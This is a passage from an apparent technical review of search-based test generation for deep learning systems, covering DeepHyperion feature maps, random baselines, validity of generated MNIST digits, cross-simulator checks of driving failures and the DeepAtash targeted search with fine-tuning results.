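To measure this, they tested inputs spaced evenly over the search space and kept the failing ones as a reference set. They then calculated the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure a method had found. Suppose the reference failures lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line. A method that finds only the one at 5 scores (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/5 = 2, and finding many more failures right next to 5 hardly improves the score. A method that finds those at 2 and 4 scores (1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.6, which is better. Unlike a count of failing cells, this measure shows how much a method has missed, but it requires so many tests that it is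 practical only for small problems.

On handwritten digits, random sampling covered the failures better than NSGA-II, a widely used Pareto method, under all three of the study's definitions of failure. On the parking system, random sampling did better under one definition and equally well under the two stricter ones. The researchers then added to NSGA-II a reward for variety and a way of replacing part of the population, both based on DeepJanus. These changes closed 52.1% of the gap on average, but random sampling was still at least as good. OMOPSO, another Pareto method, did better than NSGA-II but also failed to beat random sampling.

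The result doesn't mean that random sampling would beat DeepHyperion. The argument about the Pareto front doesn't apply to MAP-Elites, which would keep both parking scenarios if they fell in different cells. The parking problem also has only three variables, so random points cover its space quite well, while a road with ten control points has many more variables. But the study does suggest that a tool can beat DeepJanus without necessarily beating random sampling, which makes DeepJanus a poor substitute for a random baseline.

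Guided search did better than random testing in other experiments. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. On the same budget, a genetic algorithm caused twice as many collisions as random testing, and the failures were more varied. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of input disturbances that degrade a system's performance while changing the input as little as possible. It compares how well a Pareto search and random sampling find the Pareto front. The Pareto search had an area under the curve of 0.704, compared with 0.510 for random sampling. This is compatible with the findings of Sorokin and colleagues, because finding the front and covering all the failures are different goals.

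*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) comes closest to the missing experiment. It divides the possible driving situations into 216 cells and compares a generator that aimed for empty cells with a random one. The guided generator filled about 170 cells (80%). The random generator filled about 78 (36%), although it simulated more situations in the same time.

The guided generator considered 20,000 candidate situations and simulated only those that would fill a new cell, which it could do because its features were known before the car drove. DeepHyperion doesn't always have this advantage, because behavioural features can be measured only by running the simulation. Even so, the experiment makes it likely that DeepHyperion would fill more cells on a road map than a random generator. Whether it would also find failures in more cells is less certain, because DeepJanus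 came close on two of the three road maps.

Much of the data for a random baseline on roads already exists. *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) describes a contest in which entrants had to generate roads that made a car leave its lane in BeamNG's simulator. The organisers used two drivers, the simulator's own and a DAVE-2 network, and scored the tools on efficiency, effectiveness and the variety of the failures. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022) describes a set of 97,000 roads from the competition, some generated at random and others by three search tools. The records include each road's curvature and the car's position and steering angle throughout the drive. A researcher could take equal numbers of random and search-generated roads, place them on the same feature map and count the failing cells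 without simulating any new drives. To include DeepHyperion, she would have to run it with the same drivers and time budget.

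## Whether the mapped failures are real

A failing cell on a feature map means either that the classifier gave a generated digit a different label from its seed, or that the car left its lane in the simulator. Neither is necessarily a fault in the network. If mutation has turned a 5 into something people read as a 6, the classifier is right to call it a 6. A car that leaves its lane in one simulator might drive the same road without trouble in another simulator or in reality.

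### Digits that people no longer read as 5s

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, distinguish validity from label preservation. An input is valid if someone who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the possible labels. Its label is preserved if it is still the same as that of the seed, the input it was generated from. An image of a 5 that has been changed into a clear 6 is valid but has lost its label, while a shapeless smudge is invalid.

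The study compared five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. DeepJanus moves control points on the outline of a digit, using the same input model as DeepHyperion. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative network, which has learned from examples to turn a list of numbers into an image. Sinvad changes the numbers, while Feature Perturbations changes the outputs of the network's early layers.

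Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, all with 5 as the expected label. The researchers recruited 220 people online and had two of them judge each image. They dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, "label kept" is the share of valid images that people still read as a 5.

| Tool | What it changes | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept |
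|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepJanus | curves | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad | generative network | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | generative network | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |

The MNIST result for DeepJanus is encouraging for DeepHyperion's digit maps. Of its 100 apparent failures, about 89 were digits that people still read as 5s. On house numbers, the same method produced only about four such digits. Converting the colour photographs to curves reduced them to black-and-white outlines, many of which no longer looked like a 5 or any other digit.

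The generative tools made convincing digits but often the wrong ones, because the search rewarded any image that the classifier didn't label as a 5. A network that can draw all ten digits can meet that goal by drawing a 6.

The study didn't include DeepHyperion, which may do worse than DeepJanus because it is designed to fill the extreme cells of the map. Riccio and Tonella also mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good. A search probably has to distort a digit more to fool a better classifier.

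Later evidence on curve-based mutation is less favourable. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *XMutant*, use the same kind of curves for digits but choose which control point to move using a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the classifier's output. They asked ten people to name the digit in each misclassified image or say that it wasn't one. About 90% of the images were valid and about 70% kept their label, so at least three in ten of the reported failures weren't errors by the classifier. They also report a validity rate above 89%, but for film reviews, with ChatGPT as the judge.

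The baseline, DeepJanus's random mutations, did worse on both counts, and its rates fell as the number of mutations grew. This result is much worse than the 93% in the first study, but the two experiments used different classifiers, and the later one covered all ten digits instead of only 5s. The number of mutations probably matters too, so one validity rate can't describe a tool in general.

Results for generative models vary just as much. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested three kinds with 364 human judges. One was a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. With the larger of two mutation sizes, it produced 87 misclassified MNIST digits. The judges agreed that 35 were valid, but only 12 of those (14% of the 87) kept their label. For photographs of pizza, the same method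 produced 73 misclassified images. All were valid, and 63 (86%) kept their label. The diffusion model was trained on colour pictures, which may explain why it worked better for pizza than for small grey digits.

### What limits on mutation prevent

The journal version of DeepHyperion requires every digit to stay within a Euclidean distance of 2 from its seed. This limit stops small changes from adding up indefinitely, which seems to be what spoiled the DeepJanus digits in the XMutant experiment. It doesn't guarantee that a digit keeps its label, because the distance weights all pixels equally, while some pixels matter more than others to how people read a digit.

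Suppose turning three black pixels white closes the gap at the lower left of a 5. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the new image is at a distance of √3, or about 1.7, from the original. Thickening the whole stroke by raising 40 black pixels to half brightness gives a distance of √(40 × 0.25), or about 3.2. The limit allows the first change, which would make many people read a 6, but not the second, which anyone would still read as a 5.

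Smaller steps don't reliably help either. In the experiment by Maryam and colleagues, the diffusion model's share of real failures on house numbers was 23% with small mutations and 4% with large ones. On MNIST it was 14% with both. The search took more small steps to reach the same kind of image.

Generated digits that no longer match their labels can distort a map more than their average rate suggests, because they collect in particular cells. Suppose a cell contains 20 digits labelled 5, but 18 of them have closed up into 6s. If the classifier reads those 18 as 6s and the other two as 5s, it has made no mistakes, but the map shows a misbehaviour probability of 90% and the cell gets a dark border. Developers therefore most need to check the darkest cells by eye.

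The bold 5s with closed loops are an obvious case to check. If most people also read them as a 6 or a 9, the classifier made no errors to explain. Showing a few digits from each bordered cell to people who don't know the expected label would settle the question with little effort.

### Automated validators

Checking every image by hand is too slow for a search that produces thousands of failures an hour, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs images badly if they don't resemble its training data, so the validators reject any image whose reconstruction is worse than a threshold. DAIV sets the threshold using images from an unrelated collection, and SelfOracle sets it from the share of ordinary images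 that the tester is willing to reject by mistake.

The study reports that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, and calls this a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them on 96% of the MNIST images and 81% of the house numbers. SelfOracle, the more accurate validator, agreed with them on an average of 83% and 76%. Both validators accepted all 19 MNIST images that the human judges rejected.

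The validators wrongly rejected many legible digits from DeepXplore because the background contained some noise, whereas MNIST backgrounds are completely black. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct almost any texture, so they accepted every generated picture, including some that people described as showing no real object.

Neither validator checks whether an input has kept its label. In the XMutant experiment, SelfOracle accepted about 95% of the tool's digits, but people judged that only about 70% had kept their label.

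*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a validator that combines several image measurements with active learning, in which a program chooses images for a person to judge and learns from the answers. It significantly outperformed validators that used a single measurement. The method reduces the human judgement a developer needs but does not remove it.

Roads have no labels, but a road can still be invalid if no driver could stay in lane on it. Chen and colleagues applied only geometric checks, essentially the same as DeepHyperion's, which allow bends of any sharpness. A simple additional check would be to have the simulator's autopilot drive each road on which the network failed. If the autopilot stays in its lane, the road is drivable and the network's failure is real, at least in that simulator.

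### Driving the same roads in two simulators

A developer could test whether a failure depends on the simulator by repeating the drive in a digital twin, a detailed software copy of one particular vehicle. But twins are expensive, and companies rarely share them. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) proposes using two general-purpose simulators instead, called digital siblings, and trusting a failure only if it occurs in both.

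Their siblings were BeamNG and Udacity, a simulator built on the Unity game engine. To judge the method, they compared it with the digital twin of Donkey Car, a small electric car at one-sixteenth scale. The procedure had six steps:

1. Train a driving network on equal numbers of images from the two siblings and the twin.
2. Run DeepHyperion five times in each sibling, with turn count and curvature as the axes, and place all the generated roads on one map per simulator.
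3. Drive the roads from the BeamNG map in Udacity, and those from the Udacity map in BeamNG.
4. Pool the results, so that each simulator has a map of all the roads, and calculate the share of failures in each cell.
5. Multiply the two shares for each cell to get a combined failure probability.
6. Drive all the roads in the twin and compare its map with the combined one.

Moving a road between simulators is easy because each can rebuild it from the same control points. Turn count and curvature are structural features, so the road stays in the same cell. The researchers could therefore compare the maps cell by cell.

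In an invented example, a cell has ten roads, four from the BeamNG search and six from the Udacity search. In BeamNG, the car fails on three of the four and two of the six, so the share of failures is 0.5. In Udacity, it fails on one of the four and five of the six, so the share is 0.6. The combined value is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the car had never failed in Udacity, the combined value would be 0, however often it failed in BeamNG.

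The product equals the probability of failing in both simulators only if the failures are independent, which is unlikely when the same car drives the same roads. In the example, anywhere from one to three roads could fail in both, and the product would be 0.3 in every case. Since each road ran in both simulators, the researchers could have counted the shared failures directly.

### How well the siblings predicted the twin

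Biagiola and colleagues tested three network designs: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained each one twice, once on plain simulator images and once on images that another network had altered to look like photographs from a real track. DeepHyperion generated 10,260 tests for these six networks.

The table compares the maps with the twin in two ways. The correlation measures how closely the failure shares match across cells. The prediction score measures how well a map identifies the cells where the car failed at least once in the twin. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged cells that fail against the share of failing cells that are flagged, as the flagging threshold changes. A perfect map scores 1, and guessing would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2 because only about that share of the cells contained failures.

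| Network and training images | Correlation: BeamNG | Correlation: Udacity | Correlation: combined | Prediction: BeamNG | Prediction: Udacity | Prediction: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| DAVE-2, photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
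| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The combined map beat both single simulators in four of the six cases on each measure, but its lead over BeamNG was small. The average correlation was 0.55 for the combined map, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. A second simulator therefore adds little for a developer who already has the better one. But without a twin she can't tell which one is better, and using both protects her from relying on the worse one alone.

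The researchers also tried predicting the twin's failures from the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane, which can reveal a near miss. In all six cases, BeamNG alone correlated better with the twin on this measure than the combined map did.

There is some reason to expect two simulators to correct each other. On recorded images, the photo-trained DAVE-2's steering errors, measured against the autopilot's steering, were smaller in BeamNG than in the twin and larger in Udacity. Pooling the errors from both simulators brought the distribution closer to the twin's. The pooled errors were closest to the twin's for four of the six networks according to the paper's table, although its summary says five.

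DeepHyperion's published road maps all come from BeamNG, so the correlations with that simulator are the most relevant to them. These range from 0.39 to 0.73, which means a BeamNG map accounts for 15% to 54% of the variation between cells in the twin. This is enough to help choose which cells to test next, but not enough to replace testing them.

The match was also weaker for the networks that drove better. On 25 random roads in the twin, the networks trained on photo-like images completed 95% on average, compared with 69% for the others. Their combined maps had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.66 for the others. This is discouraging, because a system close to release should drive well. But the two groups also used different images, so driving skill may not be the cause.

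A developer should also consider whether it is worse to spend time on a false failure or to miss a real one. Multiplying the shares removes failures that occur in only one simulator, which saves time if she has a small budget for track tests. But if that simulator is right, the combined map hides a real fault. She could use the combined map to decide what to test first and the single maps to decide what to test later.

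The physical car did not drive any of these roads. The researchers rely on an earlier study of three networks, in which the distributions of steering angles in the twin and the real car were statistically indistinguishable. This is limited evidence, because a car could have the same overall distribution of steering angles in both settings and still leave its lane on different roads.

### A cell where both simulators agreed

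One cell on the plain DAVE-2 maps contains roads with one turn and a maximum curvature of 0.23. The car failed on all of them in both siblings, Udacity and BeamNG, and on half of them in the twin. In another cell, with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG or the twin, and multiplying the two siblings' results correctly removed the failure.

The first cell, where the car always failed, appeared on a purely structural map. The original DeepHyperion experiment found no region of frequent failure on its map of turn count and minimum radius, but here the researchers replaced minimum radius with curvature, which separates sharp bends better. The new axis may not fully explain the difference, because the network was also different and fairly weak.

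The bend may also contribute. If the curvature is per metre, 0.23 means a radius of about 4.3 metres, roughly as tight as an ordinary car can turn. A developer can't tell from agreement between two simulators whether the network steers badly or the road is undrivable, because the network will fail on an undrivable road in both. The autopilot check would be particularly useful here.

### Disagreement and chance

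Simulators can give different results on tasks other than lane-keeping. Biagiola and colleagues cite an experiment in which Borg and colleagues ran the same tests of a pedestrian detector in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and found little agreement between the results.

Even a single simulator can give different results when the same test is repeated. Amini and colleagues examined two widely used open-source simulators in five test setups and found that such flaky results were common and could significantly affect the outcome of randomised test methods.

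Illumination search is especially prone to this problem because it keeps the worst result in each cell. Suppose a car leaves its lane by chance on 5% of drives on a certain kind of road. If the search tries 20 such roads in one cell, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The failing road stays on the map because a later success can't replace it. The misbehaviour probability map is less affected, since one chance failure among 20 drives raises the cell's failure rate only to 5%.

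Repeating the drives on the map's failing roads would reveal most of the failures that happened by chance. With 20 failing cells, five repeats each and two minutes per drive, this takes a little over three hours, compared with ten hours for the original search. Using a second simulator also helps, because the same road is unlikely to fail by chance in both.

### Which systems have been mapped

Zohdinasab and colleagues mapped a digit classifier and a lane-keeping network. Their later study of explanations added a classifier of film reviews, and DeepHyperion-UAV extended the approach to drones. The digital siblings experiment added Chauffeur, which has about 100,000 parameters, and a reduced version of Epoch, which has about 26 million. That is roughly 100 times as many as NVIDIA's original DAVE-2, but still small by current standards. None of these systems is an object detector or a complete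 driving system, which would also have to recognise other road users and plan around them.

Network size probably isn't the main obstacle. DeepHyperion uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so a larger network mostly makes each test slower. Maryam and colleagues generated failures for a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, but did not place them on a feature map.

Finding a good input model is harder. DeepJanus had no usable model for ImageNet photographs, and testing an object detector would require a model of whole street scenes that a program can alter while keeping the scenes recognisable.

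Another difficulty is that each added axis multiplies the number of cells. Biagiola and colleagues suggest adding axes such as rain intensity or the number of other vehicles. With ten intervals for each of these two, a 25-by-25 road map would grow from 625 cells to 62,500. At two minutes per drive, testing one road per cell would take about 87 days of simulation.

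## Searching one chosen cell and retraining on what it yields

A system in use may receive many inputs of a kind that was rare in its training data. For example, a post office might install a digit classifier in a region where people write with a strong slant. A developer can measure the new digits and find their cell on the feature map, but to repair the classifier she needs many different failures from that cell. DeepHyperion spreads its hour of search over hundreds of cells, so it usually finds only a few failures in any one cell.

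In *DeepAtash*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) describe a search that targets a single cell. They also used the failures it found for fine-tuning, or training an existing network further on added data.

### How the search aims at a cell

The user chooses a target cell by giving a range for each feature. DeepAtash starts with 100 ordinary inputs and mutates them as DeepHyperion does. It scores each mutant on how far it is from the target cell, how close it comes to making the system fail, and how much it differs from the inputs already saved.

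The distance to the target is a number of cells. If the target runs from l to u on one axis and the input has the feature value f, the distance along that axis is

⌈(l − f) / (u − l)⌉ if f is below l

0 if f is at least l and below u

⌈(f − u) / (u − l)⌉ if f is above u

where the brackets mean rounding up. A value exactly equal to u counts as 1, because it belongs to the next cell. The program adds up the distances along all the axes. Suppose the target is a boldness of 60 to 68 bright pixels and a discontinuity of 10 to 12. A digit with 80 bright pixels and a discontinuity of 7 is ⌈12/8⌉ = 2 cells away on one axis and ⌈3/2⌉ = 2 on the other, so its distance is 4.

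Closeness to failure is the same confidence difference that DeepHyperion uses. Variety is the distance to the most similar saved input, and the researchers tried three ways of measuring it:

- Input distance compares the raw inputs. For digits, this is the Euclidean distance between the pixels. For film reviews, the study's other test case, it is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other.
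- Latent distance compares short lists of numbers that a neural network has learned to use as summaries of the inputs. A variational autoencoder summarises the digits, and a program called Doc2Vec summarises the reviews.
- Explanation distance compares the inputs' Integrated Gradients heatmaps.

The simpler version of DeepAtash uses a genetic algorithm that selects parents only by their distance to the target. The other version uses NSGA-II, the Pareto method, to optimise all three goals at once. Both save promising inputs in an archive that holds up to 81 digits or 42 reviews. An input can enter only if it is in the target cell or right next to it. Once the archive is full, a new input replaces the worst saved one only if it is better, judged first by distance to the target, then by closeness to failure, then by variety. At the end, the program discards every saved input that the classifier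 got right.

Variety therefore decides between two inputs only if they are equally close to failure. The paper doesn't mention a cap on the fitness of digits, and without one, exact ties must be rare.

### Which version found the most failures

The researchers had no data from real use, so they chose target cells from DeepHyperion's misbehaviour probability maps. For each pair of features, they picked one cell where most inputs failed, one with a misbehaviour probability of 0.8 or less, and one empty cell next to a filled one. This gave nine targets for digits and nine for reviews. They ran each version on each target ten times, for one hour per run.

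The table shows the average number of failures per run.

| Search | Variety measured by | Digits: in the cell | Digits: in it or next to it | Reviews: in the cell | Reviews: in it or next to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | input | 17.4 | 34.7 | 13.1 | 16.7 |
| Distance only | latent | 17.2 | 33.6 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Distance only | explanation | 3.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 | 15.2 |
| NSGA-II | input | 6.9 | 29.3 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
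| NSGA-II | latent | 16.0 | 41.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| NSGA-II | explanation | 2.7 | 22.6 | 10.8 | 18.2 |

(The paper's averages for reviews in the third row repeat those of another version, apparently by mistake. The values here come from its results for the individual cells.)

NSGA-II with latent distance was clearly the best version for reviews. For digits, it found the most failures in and around the target cell. Inside the cell itself, its results did not differ significantly from those of the two simpler searches that used input or latent distance, so the more complicated search has no clear benefit for a developer who cares only about that cell.

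Latent distance may work well because it ignores differences that don't matter much. Two copies of the same 5, one shifted sideways by two pixels, are far apart pixel by pixel but have similar summaries. Explanation distance did worst on digits. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps leave out useful information or calculating them takes too much of the hour.

### Targeted search against whole-map search

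The researchers then ran DeepHyperion for an hour too, with the same seeds, and counted its failures in and around the same targets. The paper calls this baseline DeepHyperion, but Zohdinasab identifies it in her thesis as the improved version, DeepHyperion-CS.

| System | Tool | Failures in the target cell | In it or next to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepAtash | 16.0 | 41.0 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion-CS | 1.4 | 17.0 |
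| Reviews | DeepAtash | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Reviews | DeepHyperion-CS | 1.7 | 5.8 |

DeepAtash found about 12 times as many failures in the target cell as the baseline did on both systems. The abstract's figure of up to 29 times is less informative, because the ratio for a single cell depends heavily on how close the baseline's count is to zero. For one digit cell, DeepAtash averaged 6.8 failures and the baseline 0.1, a ratio of 68.

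In the high-failure cell for rotation and discontinuity, the paper reports an average of 1.2 failures for DeepAtash and 2.4 for DeepHyperion-CS, which contradicts its claim that DeepAtash did better on every target.

The choice of targets favoured DeepAtash. The empty cells were ones DeepHyperion-CS had failed to reach, and the researchers picked the other targets from cells where it had generated fewer inputs than average. These are sensible targets, since a developer doesn't need a targeted search where the general one already produces plenty of failures. But the ratio would probably be smaller for an average cell.

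A whole-map search also covers every cell at once. For 12 cells like these, 12 targeted runs, one per cell, take 12 hours and yield about 16 failing digits per cell. Twelve runs of DeepHyperion-CS take just as long and should yield about 12 × 1.4 = 17 per cell, along with failures elsewhere on the map. Targeted search is worthwhile when a developer is interested in only a few cells, or in cells that the general search can't reach.

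DeepAtash's failures were also more varied. The researchers grouped similar inputs from both tools into clusters and calculated the share of clusters that each tool reached. For digits in the target cell, DeepAtash reached 55% of the clusters and DeepHyperion-CS reached 10%. Some of this difference arises because a tool with 16 inputs can reach more clusters than a tool with one or two.

DeepAtash still needs an input model through which changes can move an input towards the target. For photographs, *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* describes Detect, a tool that changes separate visual attributes inside a generative network. This gives the user similar control without curves or control points.

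### Predicting a drive instead of simulating it

A search for failing roads is much slower because the car must drive each new road before the program can measure the behavioural features and fitness.

Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024), in *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried plain DeepAtash on three targets, with ten runs of ten hours for each version of the search. Plain DeepAtash found no failures in or next to any of the targets.

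Their solution, DeepAtash-LR, replaces many of the drives with a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the result from the shape of the road. LR stands for linear regression, which predicts a value as

prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The x values describe the road, and the program sets the β values to minimise the squared errors on roads the car has already driven. Separate formulas predict the mean lateral position, the steering variation and the closeness to failure. At the start of each run, the program simulates every road to collect examples. It then fits the three formulas once and uses them for the rest of the run.

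The researchers also tested small neural networks as surrogates. After two hours of collecting examples, they compared the predictions with real simulations on 40 random roads and repeated this ten times. Linear regression did much better on lateral position, with an average error of 2.1 compared with 26.1. On the maps in the earlier journal paper, this axis covered about 54 units in up to 25 cells, so an error of 2.1 is roughly the width of one cell. (The new paper defines lateral position as the distance from the lane's margins, which supports the reading that low values mean driving close to the edge.)

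The other predictions were weaker. For closeness to failure, linear regression had an average error of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the neural network. Since the tool records every failure as −0.1, an error of 0.31 could easily make a failure look like a comfortable pass. For steering variation, the average error was 27.8, and nearly all the errors must have been about that size, because the mean squared error of 793 is barely above 27.8² = 773. If they were all overestimates or all underestimates, the formula would still rank the roads correctly but could put them in the wrong cells.

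DeepAtash-LR limits the effect of wrong predictions by simulating a road before saving it. If the formulas place a road in the target cell or next to it, the car drives the road and the program replaces the predictions with the measured values. A wrong prediction can therefore waste a simulation, but it can't put a false failure in the results. If a road belongs in the target cell but the formulas place it farther away, the program never simulates it, so this error is harder to catch. The researchers mention refitting the formulas at regular intervals as future work, which might help because the early examples may come from roads far from the target.

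### The sixtyfold lead on roads

The driving experiment again used DeepHyperion-CS as the baseline. The table shows the average number of failures that the NSGA-II version of DeepAtash-LR found in the target cell per ten-hour run. DeepAtash-LR's archive held only ten roads, so the highest possible number was ten.

| Failure share of the target on the original map | Axes | DeepAtash-LR | DeepHyperion-CS |
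|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | curvature and lane position | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Above 0.8 | curvature and turn count | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 or less | curvature and lane position | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 or less | curvature and turn count | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 or less | turn count and steering variation | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Empty | curvature and lane position | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Empty | curvature and turn count | 7.2 | 0.0 |
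| Empty | turn count and steering variation | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's claim of up to 60 times more targeted failures comes from averages over all eight cells, roughly 3.8 for DeepAtash-LR and 0.06 for the baseline, DeepHyperion-CS. The advantage is real, but the ratio depends on very few baseline failures. With ten runs per cell, the baseline found only five on-target failures in the whole experiment. If it had found ten, the ratio would have been about 30. When failures next to the target also count, DeepAtash-LR found about 5.3 per run and DeepHyperion-CS 0.95, a ratio of less than 6.

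As with digits, the researchers chose cells that DeepHyperion-CS had covered poorly and pairs of features that it had explored only to a limited extent. DeepAtash-LR did worst on the two targets that depend on steering variation and on one of the curvature and turn count targets. Poor predictions may explain the first result but not the second, since the program has exact values for a road's curvature and turn count.

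Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that targeted search for driving is feasible only with a surrogate, which goes further than their evidence. They didn't test a simpler filter that needs no surrogate. For curvature and turn count, a program could check whether a road is near the target before simulating it.

Oddly, plain DeepAtash found no failures near its three targets, while DeepHyperion-CS averaged between 0.4 and 1.5 there without aiming at them. Some of the plain version's settings may have been poorly suited to roads. The surrogate allowed only 1.4 to 2.7 times as many rounds of search in ten hours, so most of its benefit probably came from better use of the simulations.

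### Accuracy after fine-tuning

In both studies, the researchers split the failures found in and around the targets into training and test sets. They added the training set to the original training data and continued training for 6 epochs on digits, 5 on reviews and 20 on roads.

For digits and reviews, each part contained half of the failures. Accuracy on the generated test part was 0% before fine-tuning because that part contained only failures.

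| Axes | Original test set: before | After | Generated failures: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: discontinuity and boldness | 99.11% | 99.23% | 0% | 99.92% |
| Digits: rotation and discontinuity | 99.11% | 99.24% | 0% | 99.65% |
| Digits: rotation and boldness | 99.11% | 99.23% | 0% | 99.02% |
| Reviews: negative and positive words | 88.19% | 89.58% | 0% | 98.36% |
| Reviews: negative words and verbs | 88.19% | 89.56% | 0% | 99.47% |
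| Reviews: positive words and verbs | 88.19% | 89.56% | 0% | 97.35% |

For roads, the researchers trained the network on 80% of the failures and tested it on the other 20% and on ten ordinary random roads. The success rate is the share of drives in which the car stayed in its lane.

| Axes | Success on random roads: before | After | Success on generated failures: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
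| Curvature and lane position | 100% | 99% | 0% | 75% |
| Curvature and turn count | 100% | 93% | 0% | 57% |
| Turn count and steering variation | 100% | 100% | 0% | 58% |

On the random roads, the mean squared steering error fell from 0.0006 to 0.0003 in all three cases, yet the car left its lane in 7% of drives after one of the fine-tunings. The researchers call the drop in success rate statistically insignificant, but ten roads are too few to rule out a real loss.

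### Did the networks get better at the target cell?

The jump from 0% to 99% on digits may overstate the improvement, because the training and test digits came from the same searches. One search can save several slightly different mutants of a single 5, and a random split will often put some of them in each set. The network may then pass the test because it trained on nearly identical digits. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) warns that a retrained model may only remember its new training examples, and recommends retesting it on other failures. The DeepAtash experiments technically do this, but a stricter split would keep all the mutants of one seed in the same set.

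Every generated digit was also a 5, and every generated review was positive. A network could therefore do well on the generated digits by classifying anything in that region as a 5. The researchers would have needed 3s and 6s from the same cell to notice this.

The original test set isn't independent either, because the searches took their seeds from it. A mutated digit stays within a distance of 2 from its seed, so the fine-tuned classifier had trained on correctly labelled close copies of some test images. The gain of 0.12 or 0.13 percentage points is 12 or 13 more correct images out of 10,000. In the study of explanations, a classifier of the same design misclassified 11 of the test set's 5s, so corrections to 5s alone could account for nearly all of the gain. The paper doesn't give results for each digit, which would show whether they did.

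Results on the reviews improved by about 1.4 points, which is harder to attribute to copied seeds. But the extra epochs alone may have helped, especially as the learning rate for the reviews was low. Neither study reports a control network given the same extra training on only the original data, so the extra training may also explain the lower steering errors.

The ten random roads are the only test data in the two studies that are independent of the targeted search. The driving network kept most of its ability on them, but its success rate couldn't rise because it was already 100% before fine-tuning. The improvement on the generated roads may also be partly luck. A car that left its lane by chance when the search tested a road might stay in lane the next time without any fine-tuning. The researchers set the starting success rate at 0% because every road in the set had failed once, and they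 don't report testing the original network on those roads again.

Neither study measured the gain on independent inputs from the target cell. This would be fairly easy for roads. A researcher could randomly select roads with the target cell's curvature and turn count from the 97,000 competition roads, and have the network drive them before and after fine-tuning.

Studies without feature maps provide better evidence that retraining on failures can also help in other situations. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) slightly varied a car's position, angle and speed on a track until they found pairs of starting states where the car could handle one but not the other. They kept the pairs from which an autopilot could avoid the failure, recorded its steering and retrained two DAVE-2 networks on the recordings. The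 retrained networks' average success rate on a separate set of tracks was up to three times as high as before, though this was still in simulation.

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) goes further by testing on real images. Its networks label each pixel of a road scene or a Martian landscape. Retraining on realistic versions of the simulated failures improved their results on real-world images, and worked better than retraining on the plain simulator images. In a later experiment on Mars images, Attaoui and Pastore found that images from a guided search were more useful for retraining than images from a random approach (*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, 2025). The DeepAtash studies did not make that comparison, so it is unclear whether their networks needed failures from the target cell or would have improved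 as much with any additional inputs from it.

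## Axes learned by a neural network

DeepHyperion and DeepAtash need people to write a formula for each axis and design an input model that a program can mutate. This worked for digits and roads, but Zohdinasab and colleagues had no such formulas or input model for ordinary photographs. Their later tool, DeepTheia, takes its axes from inside a neural network and makes new photographs with an image generator. These axes have no names, but DeepTheia still uses MAP-Elites and produces the same kind of grid.

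### Why photographs defeat hand-made axes

Counting bright pixels measures boldness in MNIST because every image shows one white shape on a black background, at about the same size. In a photograph of a pizza, the same count depends on the tablecloth, the lighting and the camera's distance. A developer might suspect that her network fails on sliced pizzas or pizzas half hidden by a hand, but measuring either property would require a program that can recognise slices or hands. ImageNet also has 1,000 categories, and axes designed for one, such as pizzas, would be of little use for another, such as teddy bears.

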